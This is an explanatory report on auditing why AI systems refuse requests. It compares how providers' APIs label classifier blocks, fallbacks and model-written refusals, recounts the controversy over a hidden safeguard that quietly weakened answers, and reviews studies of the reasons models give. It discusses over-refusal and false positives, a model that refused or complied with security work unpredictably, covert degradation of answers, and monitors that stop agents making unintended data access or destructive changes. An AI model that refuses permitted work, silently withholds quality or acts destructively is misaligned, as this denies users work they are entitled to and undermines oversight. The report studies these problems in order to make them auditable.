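# Making the reasons for AI refusals auditable by outside researchers and regulators

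## What an AI refusal is and who decides it

An AI refusal is a decision not to give the output that a user asked for. The service may block the request, decline it in a written reply, or hand it to a weaker model to answer. Every large chatbot refuses some requests, to prevent misuse, to stay within the law, or to keep a product to its purpose. Any of several pieces of software behind the chat window can make that decision, and the user can seldom tell which one did. If refusals were auditable, AI companies would record the cause of each one, and some outsiders could check the record.

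Users currently learn little from a refusal, as a case involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant shows. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny describes asking Copilot to summarize an article in the online magazine +972 about Project Lavender, an AI system that, the magazine reported, was directing Israeli bombing in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". It also declined to summarize a report on AI in the Gaza war by the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Both texts were free to read online, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarized them without a warning. Copilot refused again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting her paper.

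She suggests three explanations: a block that the developer imposed because of the geopolitics, a precaution against hazardous information, or a filter for graphic content. These are guesses about the reason for the refusal, not about which piece of software refused. According to a note that Microsoft (2026) has since published on how consumer Copilot works, classifiers screen the prompt, a scanner checks uploaded files, the model follows a hidden system message, and further classifiers screen the answer. Any of these could have caused the refusal. Copilot runs partly on models from OpenAI, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT complied, which is weak evidence that the refusal came from a layer Microsoft added. But the two products may have used different versions, and Microsoft also does safety work on the models themselves.

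Researchers often define refusal more narrowly than an audit would need. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a system declines a request "to maintain safety and ethical standards". This definition excludes requests that are blocked before a model writes a response, and restrictions that a business imposes for reasons unrelated to safety. Inability does not count as refusal, as when an assistant cannot draw a picture because it has no image tool.

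### One request, six places to stop it

Suppose a biologist gives an AI assistant the genome of a virus and asks how it differs from a known strain. A laboratory software company built the assistant on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic has documented most of the points at which such a request could fail.

Whether an AI refuses a request can depend first on the account that sends it. Anthropic explained at the launch that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for vetted organizations. Life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Two biologists could therefore send the same sentence and get different results. Microsoft may suspend Copilot users after serious or repeated violations, and the wording of their requests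 then no longer matters. Limits like these are policy rules, which are written restrictions set by the provider or the business deploying the model. Ordinary software can enforce many of them without AI.

Next, the request goes through an input classifier. This is a type of safety classifier, a separate model that scores a request or an answer and can block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, such checks run on every request to Fable 5 and cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. The biologist's question may be harmless, but the attached sequence or a paper the assistant found online may still trigger the classifier. This is likely in her field because Anthropic counts virology among the "dual-use" subjects, which can be used for medicine or weapons, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology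 research.

If the request passes, the main model reads it along with the software company's instructions, which the biologist probably cannot see. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. The model should comply, because the airline plausibly doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. The software company might similarly limit its assistant to questions about its software. The model would then refuse the genome request because it is off topic, not because it involves viruses.

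If no such instruction settles the matter, the model weighs the request on its merits. Anthropic's guidance discourages refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms, but it also prohibits real help towards biological weapons, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the occasional malicious user could do too much damage. Comparing two strains is some distance from such help, though providing laboratory methods would be closer. If the model declines, it must make that clear, but it need not give its reasons. The term "model judgment" covers any refusal that the main model writes itself as a result of its training and instructions, including refusals at this stage and the previous one.

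A refusal can also come partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that intervene while a response is being sent to the user, so the biologist might receive two paragraphs but not the rest.

The last possibility is fallback, which means passing a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model instead of declining it. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 5 takes over flagged biology requests by default, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The laboratory company, however, reaches Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface. There, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a flagged request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. Whether the biologist gets a weaker answer or none may therefore depend on a company that had no part in the original decision. Opus 5 also has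 its own safety systems and can block her request too. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so that model also receives later questions that no classifier would have flagged.

A false positive is a refusal of a request that the provider's own rules allow. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 do not allow most virology, so a refusal of a virologist's routine request need not be a false positive or anyone's mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It also kept a safety margin, which means the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely benign. If a patient's question about lab results is blocked because it falls within that margin, the refusal is a false positive.

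### Why a cause needs two entries

Model judgment, classifiers and policy rules overlap as explanations for a refusal. Anthropic's biology classifier learns from a written set of rules, which the company also calls a constitution. In August 2026, staff rewrote those rules to reduce false positives, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A block by that classifier therefore also applies a written rule. The main model, which Anthropic trains towards a different document, has its own instruction against helping with biological weapons, so either component could stop a dangerous request under the same prohibition.

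Classifiers can also enforce rules with quite different purposes. One of Fable 5's classifiers catches requests about building the most advanced language models, such as the design of large training systems. In the system card, Anthropic justifies this mainly by the danger of speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards, and adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, cites only the commercial terms. An engineer at a rival firm who learned only that "a classifier" had stopped a request would not know whether the rule concerned safety or competition.

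The cause of a refusal therefore consists of the component that decided to refuse and the rule it was enforcing. The grid below gives an example of each combination.

| Deciding component | Provider's safety rule | Provider's legal or commercial rule | Deploying business's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account system or fixed check** | An unverified account lacks advanced biology capabilities | An automatic check rejects an input on copyright grounds | A hospital's blocklist stops prompts that contain patient numbers |
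| **Safety classifier** | A biology classifier flags the virus genome | A classifier flags work on a competing AI model | A school's own filter flags a question about weapons |
| **Main model** | The model declines to help with a biological weapon | The model declines to help someone infringe a copyright | An airline's assistant declines to discuss the weather |

The hospital and the school are invented, and the other cells follow Anthropic's documents. The two entries also have different remedies. If the classifier misread a request that the rules allow, engineers can retrain it. If the rule does cover virology, retraining won't help, because the biologist's disagreement is with whoever wrote the rule.

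The second entry is hardest to fill in for the bottom row. Anthropic asks its models to make an overall judgment in unclear cases, so there may be no single rule to name. It also says it may use some of its more specific guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them broadly. An accurate entry would sometimes have to be "no specific rule" or the name of a rule that outsiders cannot look up.

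### Who would read the record

A refusal log has one entry per request, recording whether the system refused and what caused it. Five kinds of reader might want the log for different purposes.

The biologist wants to appeal but first has to know whom to contact. If a classifier wrongly blocked the request, the biologist would report it to Anthropic, which invites such reports through a feedback button. If an account limit caused the refusal, the biologist would apply to the verification programme, and if the software company set the restriction, the biologist would email that company. Microsoft tells its own employees where to report problems when workplace Copilot rejects a prompt. User studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that people generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative.

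Developers, such as the laboratory company, could use the same record to fix their products. Anthropic already advises them to track how often refusals occur, because a high rate can indicate a problem in their prompts. The company might discover that one careless line in its instructions was causing the model to refuse half its customers' questions.

A log that named the component behind each refusal would let researchers distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by a filter, which look identical from outside. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of how AI models handle biological research prompts, found that the provider's identity explained more of the variation in refusals than any other factor. But it could attribute the gap between Anthropic and its competitors only to the whole "deployed access path", which includes both the model and any filters.

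Regulators would use the log to enforce rules. They could compare the reasons a company gives with the causes it recorded, across thousands of cases instead of in one complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes online platforms explain their restrictions on users' content. A competition authority might be interested in the classifier that stops work on rival models, and would need to know which rule was behind a refusal as well as which component produced it.

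The public judges broader questions, such as whether a company should withhold summaries of published journalism about a war. El Touny regards the Copilot refusal as closer to censorship than protection. To test that view, readers need to know the rule and how often it applies, but they don't need to see anyone's conversation. A transparency report, a periodic publication of totals, could show how often the rule applies.

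The five need different things, so a provider could give each a different amount of detail about the same decision. This is called graded disclosure. The biologist might learn that a biology classifier stopped her request under the dual-use rule. A regulator might also see the classifier's score and the version of the rule in force that day. The public would see her case only as part of a monthly count of refusals.

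### Logging, disclosure and audit

Logging is keeping a record of what happened, and disclosure is telling someone outside the company about it. An audit is an independent check of the record, or of the company's statements, against what the system did. Each can happen without the others.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards against advanced AI development that weakened the model's answers without switching models. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", the company wrote in the system-card passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's estimate that they would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic evidently could detect such requests and estimate their number, though that does not prove that it kept an entry for each. The 319-page system card disclosed the practice,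 but users could not learn whether a particular answer had been weakened. Researchers protested, and within a day Anthropic apologized and reversed course. According to the company statement that Willison reproduced, flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and flagged API requests would return a reason.

At the same launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models and promised to log every time a person accesses that data. The stored traffic could help reconstruct refusals, but retaining it does not give outsiders access to it.

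A user can also be told of a refusal that has no usable log entry. When the main model writes that it cannot help, the refusal is ordinary text, so a log that includes only the refusals marked by the classifiers will omit it.

Outsiders can test a company's safeguards without users learning anything about their own refusals. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions of its models with and without the training that makes them decline harmful requests, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Those testers were looking for dangerous requests that get through. Checking whether the reason given for a refusal is the true one would need a different audit. Companies can also publish figures that no outsider has checked. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its revised classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, a figure that came from its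 own testing.

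## What providers tell users and developers about a refusal today

AI companies give most information about individual refusals to software developers. A developer's program sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API) and receives a reply in labelled fields, such as the text, the model's name and a code for why the text ended. Some of these fields record refusals. A person using the product sees only what the product's maker passes on. In 2026 the fields used by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft differed so much that the same blocked request could produce a very different record at each company.

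### Codes for blocked requests

Suppose the biologist's virus genome triggers a classifier on Fable 5. The laboratory company's software receives a reply that counts as a success in ordinary web traffic, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. The reply has the stop reason `refusal` and a short record called `stop_details`, in which Anthropic gives a category and an explanation in plain English. There are five categories:

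- `cyber`: help with malware or with exploiting software flaws
- `bio`: biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods
- `frontier_llm`: development of competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`: attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy
- `general_harms`: any other area of the usage policy

The category also determines whether Anthropic charges for a request refused before any output. It identifies a policy area, which is broader than a rule. From `bio` alone, the biologist can't tell whether her genome, her question or a paper the assistant found online triggered the classifier. The code also doesn't show that she asked for anything dangerous, since Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger any category except `reasoning_extraction`.

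When a refusal fits none of the five categories, both the category and the explanation are empty, which Anthropic describes as "a normal, permanent value". Anyone counting refusals by cause would need to count these separately. The explanation is a poor basis for counting because Anthropic may reword it at any time and tells developers to display it, not to write software that depends on it. A log could record both the category, for totals, and the exact explanation, as evidence of what the developer received.

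The record also doesn't identify the component that made the decision. Developers have to know from the documentation that this stop reason means a classifier intervened. They can sometimes tell when it intervened, because a refusal may arrive before any output or partway through an answer. But if the laboratory company has set up a fallback and requests whole answers instead of a continuous stream, the API drops the unfinished answer. Only the counts of text processed then distinguish a refusal partway through from one at the start.

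Anthropic records fallback in more detail. A block in the reply identifies the model that declined, the model that took over and the category that triggered the change. A separate list covers every attempt, so the developer can see both refusals if the second model also declined. For about an hour after a fallback, however, the API can send further messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model. Replies to those messages don't include the block, because no classifier flagged the messages and there is no trigger to report. The developer must check the list of attempts to notice that Fable 5 did not process them.

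According to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, Google returns a "block reason" for a blocked prompt and a "finish reason" for an interrupted answer. Several of the values identify a mechanism, such as a match with a term on a blocklist, a block by Model Armor (Google's separate screening service), or the detection of a likely jailbreak, which is an attempt to trick a model past its safeguards. A hospital with its own blocklist could therefore tell whether its own rule or Google's safety rules caused a refusal.

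Other values are much vaguer. `OTHER` can mean a problem with the prompt's language or an unlisted kind of harm, and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` means only that the content is prohibited. The definitions can also mislead a researcher about whether the model or a filter made the decision. Google defines the finish reason `SAFETY` as the model having stopped generating, but adds a note about content filters blocking the output. A researcher who relied on the definition alone would attribute a filter's decision to the model.

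### Scores and severity levels

A score can distinguish a clear violation from a borderline one, which a code doesn't do. For each category of harm, Google Cloud can return a probability and a severity, each as a level and as a number, and indicate whether that rating caused the block. A joke about a slap, for example, might be rated as almost certainly violent but low in severity. A researcher investigating false positives could start with blocks that had low scores.

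A score is only useful alongside the threshold that applied, and Google lets customers set some thresholds themselves. If Gemini 2.0 generates an image and the system detects a minor in it, Google replaces any lower threshold the customer chose and records the override in a field of the rating. The field exists only for this case, which accounts for very few refusals, but it shows that an interface can record whether the provider's or the customer's setting took precedence.

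Microsoft reports how severe the content is but gives no probability. Its cloud service, Azure, lets businesses run OpenAI's models behind Microsoft's filters. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which covers the older version of its developer portal, describes four standard categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, the prompt and the answer get separate results, which give a severity level from safe to high and a true-or-false value for whether the filter blocked the content. In Microsoft's example, the filters block content of medium and high severity but allow content of low severity. None of the four categories fits the biologist's request.

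Optional detectors look for jailbreaks, personal information, copyrighted text, and instructions hidden in material the model reads. Microsoft records separately whether each detector found something and whether it blocked anything, because a business can run a detector without having it block content. When a detector finds code copied from a public repository, the record can include a link to the original and its licence, so the developer can check the finding.

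Microsoft returns these annotations for requests that pass as well as for those it blocks, which helps auditors. If a filter blocked 200 prompts rated "medium" for violence, an auditor could conclude little from that number without knowing how many other prompts with the same rating passed.

OpenAI can also supply moderation scores alongside an answer if a developer asks. OpenAI notes that the model still generates normally, and leaves the developer to decide what to do with the result. The scores could explain a refusal by the developer's own filter, but not one by OpenAI.

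### Refusals that the model writes

If the laboratory company has told its assistant to discuss only the company's software, the model itself declines the genome request. Anthropic distinguishes three types of refusal in its guide for developers. Classifier refusals have the stop reason described above. Requests that fail input or copyright checks return an error in the 400 range, which is the web's general class for faulty requests. Refusals by the model arrive as "standard text responses", with no code.

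Software that doesn't read the text of a reply can't distinguish a model-written refusal from a successful answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives `end_turn` as the code for a reply that finished naturally, and `stop_details` is empty in such replies. Google's closest equivalent is `STOP`, and its list of codes has no value for a model that declined. Microsoft's annotations cover only its filters and detectors.

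OpenAI goes further than the others by giving refusals a separate output type, which a program can detect without interpreting the wording. OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* describes this type as "a refusal from the model" and includes a field for the model's explanation. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes answers follow a format chosen by the developer, and lists detectable refusals among the feature's benefits.

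The marker is for "safety-based" refusals, so it may not appear when an airline's assistant declines to discuss the weather. Some refusals in ordinary chats may also lack it, since OpenAI presents it as an advantage of one feature. Still, the marker shows that a provider can label at least some of a model's judgments.

### Suspended accounts and stopped agents

A provider may refuse a request because of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company monitors traffic to its more capable models for suspicious activity. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access. Requests then return the error `cyber_policy`, so even a harmless question would fail during that period.

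The same error can also mean that OpenAI objected to the request itself. For organizations with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI does not store, OpenAI also checks individual requests, and a suspicious one can return `cyber_policy` even though the account remains open. In both cases, developers can tell the policy area from the code, but not whether a classifier or an account limit caused the refusal. They need to know which, because rewording the request won't lift a suspension.

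Who loses access depends partly on whether the developer uses safety identifiers. Each identifier is a stable code attached to one user's requests, usually a scrambled email address or username. One person's cybersecurity requests can lead OpenAI to suspend a whole organization if it doesn't use identifiers, but with them OpenAI can restrict only that person, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and adds that they let the company give developers more useful feedback about violations.

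OpenAI has a harsher process for suspicious biology and chemistry requests. It may delay an answer while it runs more checks, and stop the request if a check fails. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an "identifier blocked" error. The company says it currently cannot unblock individual identifiers. By contrast, customers who think a cybersecurity limit is wrong can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

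OpenAI also stops agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the system blocks a conversation, the API returns the error `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI stresses that a flag is only a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the user broke a policy.

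Developers can then retrieve a safety alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four possible error types: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity, and "other". The alert also has a `reason` field, but OpenAI derives its text from the error type, so it gives an investigator no additional information. In the company's example, the type is `potentially_unintended_data_access` and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access."

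Customers with zero data retention have stronger privacy but do not receive even that sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its alerts are not "a complete audit history" and that an alert marked as paused does not confirm that the agent stopped. A log of such cases would need to record what the agent did after the block.

### The four interfaces compared

The comparison below covers what a developer receives through each API when a request is refused. "Rule" means the policy enforced by the component that refused the request, given as precisely as the provider identifies it.

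| Provider | Deciding component named? | Rule named? | Score given? | Model's own refusal coded? | Can the user appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only in the documentation, which links the code to classifiers | Policy area, sometimes empty | No | No | Feedback and support; verification programmes for some work |
| OpenAI | Partly; `cyber_policy` can mean a flagged request or a suspended account | Policy area or error type | Optional moderation scores, which do not explain OpenAI's own blocks | Yes, for some refusals | Support can review cybersecurity limits; blocked identifiers stay blocked |
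| Google Cloud | Sometimes, as with blocklists and Model Armor | Broad category | Probability and severity | No | No route in the response; customers can change some thresholds |
| Microsoft | Yes, for each filter or detector | Harm category or type of detector | Severity level for standard categories | No | No route in the annotations; customers can change some filter settings |

No provider identifies the specific written rule or the version in force. Each of the other items is available in some form from at least one provider, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the main reason others omit it. The companies designed these fields to help developers keep products running. A broad category is enough for a developer deciding whether to retry a request, but not for someone checking whether a company followed its own policy.

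### What people see in an app

In Anthropic's own apps, the biologist would see the notice and the label naming the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the areas that can trigger a switch, but does not say that the notice identifies which one did. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and she can edit the message or send it to another model. Anthropic says it uses reports sent through the feedback button to improve the safeguards, but it doesn't promise a decision on her case.

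What happens to a flagged request depends on the model and the topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while both models block attempts to extract internal reasoning without offering another model. Anthropic also says it is using "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. Neither the notice nor the API's category would show that a person's account had determined the outcome.

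ChatGPT users may see a notice that an additional check is running. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the answer continues if the system can provide it safely, and that otherwise ChatGPT may not show the content. The notice alone does not mean that the user broke a rule. People whose legitimate requests repeatedly fail can contact support, but OpenAI asks them for the exact message, the model, the time and, if possible, the request ID. In effect, users have to keep their own record of refusals, although OpenAI is better placed to do so.

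When OpenAI stops an agent, app users can learn more about the reason than developers can. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open "Review findings" and read a full explanation. If they judge that the agent acted correctly, they can sometimes let it continue. A developer using the API gets a category description and cannot resume the conversation. OpenAI cannot provide the fuller explanation in some cases, such as on mobile devices or with zero data retention.

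Customers of the laboratory company are in a weaker position than users of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own apps because the company writes the refusal message they see. The company receives the category and the name of the fallback model. Anthropic recommends "user-friendly messages" for refusals, but the company could show the category and a way to complain, write "Something went wrong", or show an answer from Opus without mentioning that Fable 5 had declined. Better API fields won't help the biologist unless someone is responsible for passing the information on.

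### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

These fields and notices appear only if the provider chooses to reveal that it has intervened. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it had decided not to tell users about interventions by one safeguard. That safeguard, against the development of frontier language models, appeared only in the system card. The launch announcement described three others, which were classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Requests they flagged would go to Opus 4.8, and users would be told each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that reproduces the original system card passage, calls the fourth safeguard's omission from the announcement "quite misleading".

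Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The targets included systems for training models across many computers and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it could alter the prompt before it reached the model, use "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training to change its behavior. It expected little effect on other work. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the affected 0.03% of traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Most users would never encounter the safeguard, but it could affect the main work of the few organizations that build models.

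Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. The system card gave safety and commercial reasons for the restriction, and Anthropic added national security after the criticism began. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the safeguards stopped Claude from helping foreign adversaries optimize their chips. All three reasons could be sincere, but a log that gave only one of them as the rule would leave out part of Anthropic's account.

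The main argument for hiding the safeguard was that it would let Anthropic release the model sooner. According to the developer statement that Willison reproduced, people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company must first make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic also believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and cause very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that automated attackers learn from each failed attempt, and that a slightly worse answer gives them less information than a notice. The essay then asks why Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, where the stakes seem higher.

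Many critics objected to the secrecy itself. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was "misleading their users" and that he could not trust the model for his own work. He asked why the company had not used a visible classifier, as it did for other subjects. Policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

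Secrecy also removes a way of correcting mistakes. People often report false positives when they can see them, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits such complaints with improving Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Users can't report an intervention they don't know about. The essay warns that the safeguard could also expand without anyone outside noticing, because users would see only a general decline in quality. Much AI safety research involves training models or studying their internals, and the author's friends in the field were already unsure whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

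Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so a refusal notice would not resolve their objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others, and that this would increase its lead. Goldman reported that Ball told followers the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. By contrast, the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defended Anthropic's right to restrict competitors but called the hidden method "a serious mistake".

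On June 10, Anthropic apologized and reversed course, making the safeguard visible but leaving the restriction in place. In a note the next day, Lambert welcomed the quick response but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. It states in the card's changelog that an earlier version described the initial safeguard, and it still discusses that version in the chapter on the model's welfare. But the section that introduced the safeguard now describes only a visible classifier and omits the original explanation of secrecy and the 0.03% estimate. Readers who want the original wording of that section must find an older copy or a quotation such as Willison's. A log entry that cited "the system card" would therefore refer to different policies before and after the revision, so an entry needs the version of the rule as well as its name.

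A spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives with the visible version while the company refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* commented that Anthropic had switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said Opus 4.8's work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that users can't reliably detect a weaker model from the quality of its answers.

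The problem seems to have eased. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but did not publish the rates. It has since applied a similar classifier to Opus 5.5. When the classifier blocks a request, developers can now see the category `frontier_llm`, which the original design would not have shown them.

### What a log has to count

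A log built from stop codes would have missed the original Fable 5 safeguard, because the same model answered and Anthropic had planned no visible sign of the intervention. A refusal log should include deliberately weakened answers, where part of the system withholds output that the user would otherwise have received, even though the user still gets text. It should not include answers that are wrong only because the model made a mistake.

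The same test excludes many failures that look like refusals to a user. An overloaded server, a rate limit and an answer that reaches its maximum length all leave the user without the full output, but nobody has judged the request. Google Cloud lists length limits and malformed software calls among the same finish reasons as safety blocks, so a log that counted every value except normal completion would overcount refusals. A check that delays an answer and then allows it also doesn't count. A failed copyright check is a refusal, even though Anthropic returns it in the same class of error as badly formed input.

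To include refusals written by the model in its log, the provider could have the model mark them, as OpenAI does in some cases, or use a separate classifier to find them in the text. The classifier would make mistakes, particularly when a model answers half a question and declines the rest, so the log should show whether an entry came from the component that refused or from a classifier that later labeled the reply a refusal.

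Some decisions affect many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags the biologist's first message and the API sends her next ten to a weaker model, a count of classifier decisions shows one refusal, although she received eleven weaker answers. Counting eleven decisions would also be wrong, so each later entry should record that the fallback continued and identify the decision that started it. The same applies to requests that fail during an account suspension.

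One request can also lead to several decisions. Fable 5 may decline it, and then Opus may decline it too. An agent may send parts of a task to other agents, each of which can be refused separately, so Anthropic advises developers to plan for several refusals within one turn of a conversation. The log should keep one entry per request to the service, list every decision within it in order, and link the requests that belong to the same task. An alert counts as a refusal only if it stops the work, and when OpenAI's monitoring stops an agent midway, the entry should also record which actions the agent had already completed.

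Requests that a filter flags but allows belong in a separate record, like Microsoft's annotations. Without that record, an auditor could count how often a rule led to a refusal but not how often the provider chose to let similar requests through.

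## Whether the recorded reason is the real one

A refusal log can count every refusal correctly and still record the wrong reasons. The entry for the biologist's request might record which component blocked it, which rule that component was applying, or why the component classified her request under that rule. Software can record the component exactly, but someone has to assign the rule, and investigators can only infer the reason for the classification.

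### From event to explanation

When a classifier blocks a request, the provider's software has to act on the result by ending the reply or calling another model. The same software can record the classifier's name, version and score at that moment. A bug or a dishonest company could falsify the entry, but recording it requires no interpretation.

The rule is less certain because it depends on a label. Anthropic's developers decided in advance that blocks by the biology classifier would carry the category `bio`. That label identifies the rule they meant the classifier to enforce, but the classifier may have learned a slightly different one during training. If it reacted to any long string of genetic letters, every block would still be recorded under the rule on biological harm.

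A refusal that the model writes has no such label unless someone reads the reply and adds one. Readers can mostly agree on whether a reply is a refusal, but they agree much less about the thinking it contains. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used an AI judge to label thousands of replies and had two people check 200 of the labels. It measured each person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The scores were 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the model had helped, deflected or refused outright, but 0.59 and 0.51 on whether the reply had seriously considered the user's grounds for breaking a rule.

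Finding out why a component refused a request is even harder than finding out which component did. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its own code, using a version without the additional safeguards of publicly available models, so any refusals almost certainly came from the model itself. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup, although the code was identical. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, and rewording the request changed the answer. Cloudflare didn't report how often this happened. But a log entry reading "model judgment, cybersecurity" would have been accurate for these refusals and still not explained why they occurred.

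### The reasons that models write

The easiest way to record a reason is to copy the one in the model's reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons models give in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family, and collected 3,200 responses. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm; 132 came from a benchmark of harmful requests and 68 from real chatbot conversations.

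The researchers first coded whether each reply delivered what the user had asked for, regardless of what the reply said it would do. They then sorted the refusals into four groups. The model could object that the act was harmful, illegal or wrong (an ethical refusal), cite its own rules or guidelines (policy), cite a missing tool, missing knowledge or the limits of being an AI (inability), or give no reason (a bare refusal). Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies and agreed on every action and every reason. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. It chose the same reason as the researchers for 72 of the 77 refusals in those 100 replies.

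The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases and wrote a refusal in 77%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and the model returned no reply. Of the written refusals, 70% gave ethical grounds, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. These shares varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

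These percentages describe how the refusals were worded. The coders agreed perfectly on what each reply contained, which shows that the categories are clear, but they had no information about how the model had produced it. Company policy could have caused more than 6% of the refusals, because companies train models to follow written policies, and a model can learn to express a company's rule as a moral objection.

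A policy cited in a model's reasoning can be missing from its answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reproduces the reasoning that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote about a request for help equipping a fentanyl laboratory. The reasoning cites a policy on "illicit behavior" and concludes that the model must refuse. The user receives only a one-line apology with no reason. Under the coding scheme of Li and colleagues, this would count as a bare refusal.

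Stated reasons can also change with a model's settings. When Li and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, bare refusals fell from 18% to 9% and those citing ethical grounds rose from 75% to 83%. A log based on reply text could record this as a change in the grounds for refusal, even if the provider had not changed its rules.

The researchers left the 2% of requests that were filtered out of the coding because their categories cover only what a model writes. A log of components would be most reliable for these requests, since the reply text doesn't show why they were refused.

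### Changing what the reason names

A counterfactual test checks a stated reason by changing the feature it names and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose the model tells the biologist that it declined because her sequence comes from a dangerous virus. An investigator could substitute a sequence from a harmless virus and resend the otherwise unchanged message. If the model still declines, the dangerous sequence was not necessary for the refusal, and the stated reason is incomplete at best. If the model answers, the sequence may have mattered, or any edit might have had the same effect, so the investigator also needs a control, such as an irrelevant edit of the same length.

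Repeating each prompt matters too, because models choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the setting that controls how much the output varies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. With the setting that should remove randomness, 5% to 12% still did, although inconsistent labelling by the AI judge explains some of that.

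Suppose the model declines the biologist's original request in seven runs out of ten. A single answer after the edit is weak evidence, because she had a three-in-ten chance of getting one anyway. Ten answers in a row would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen only about six times in a million if the edit had no effect.

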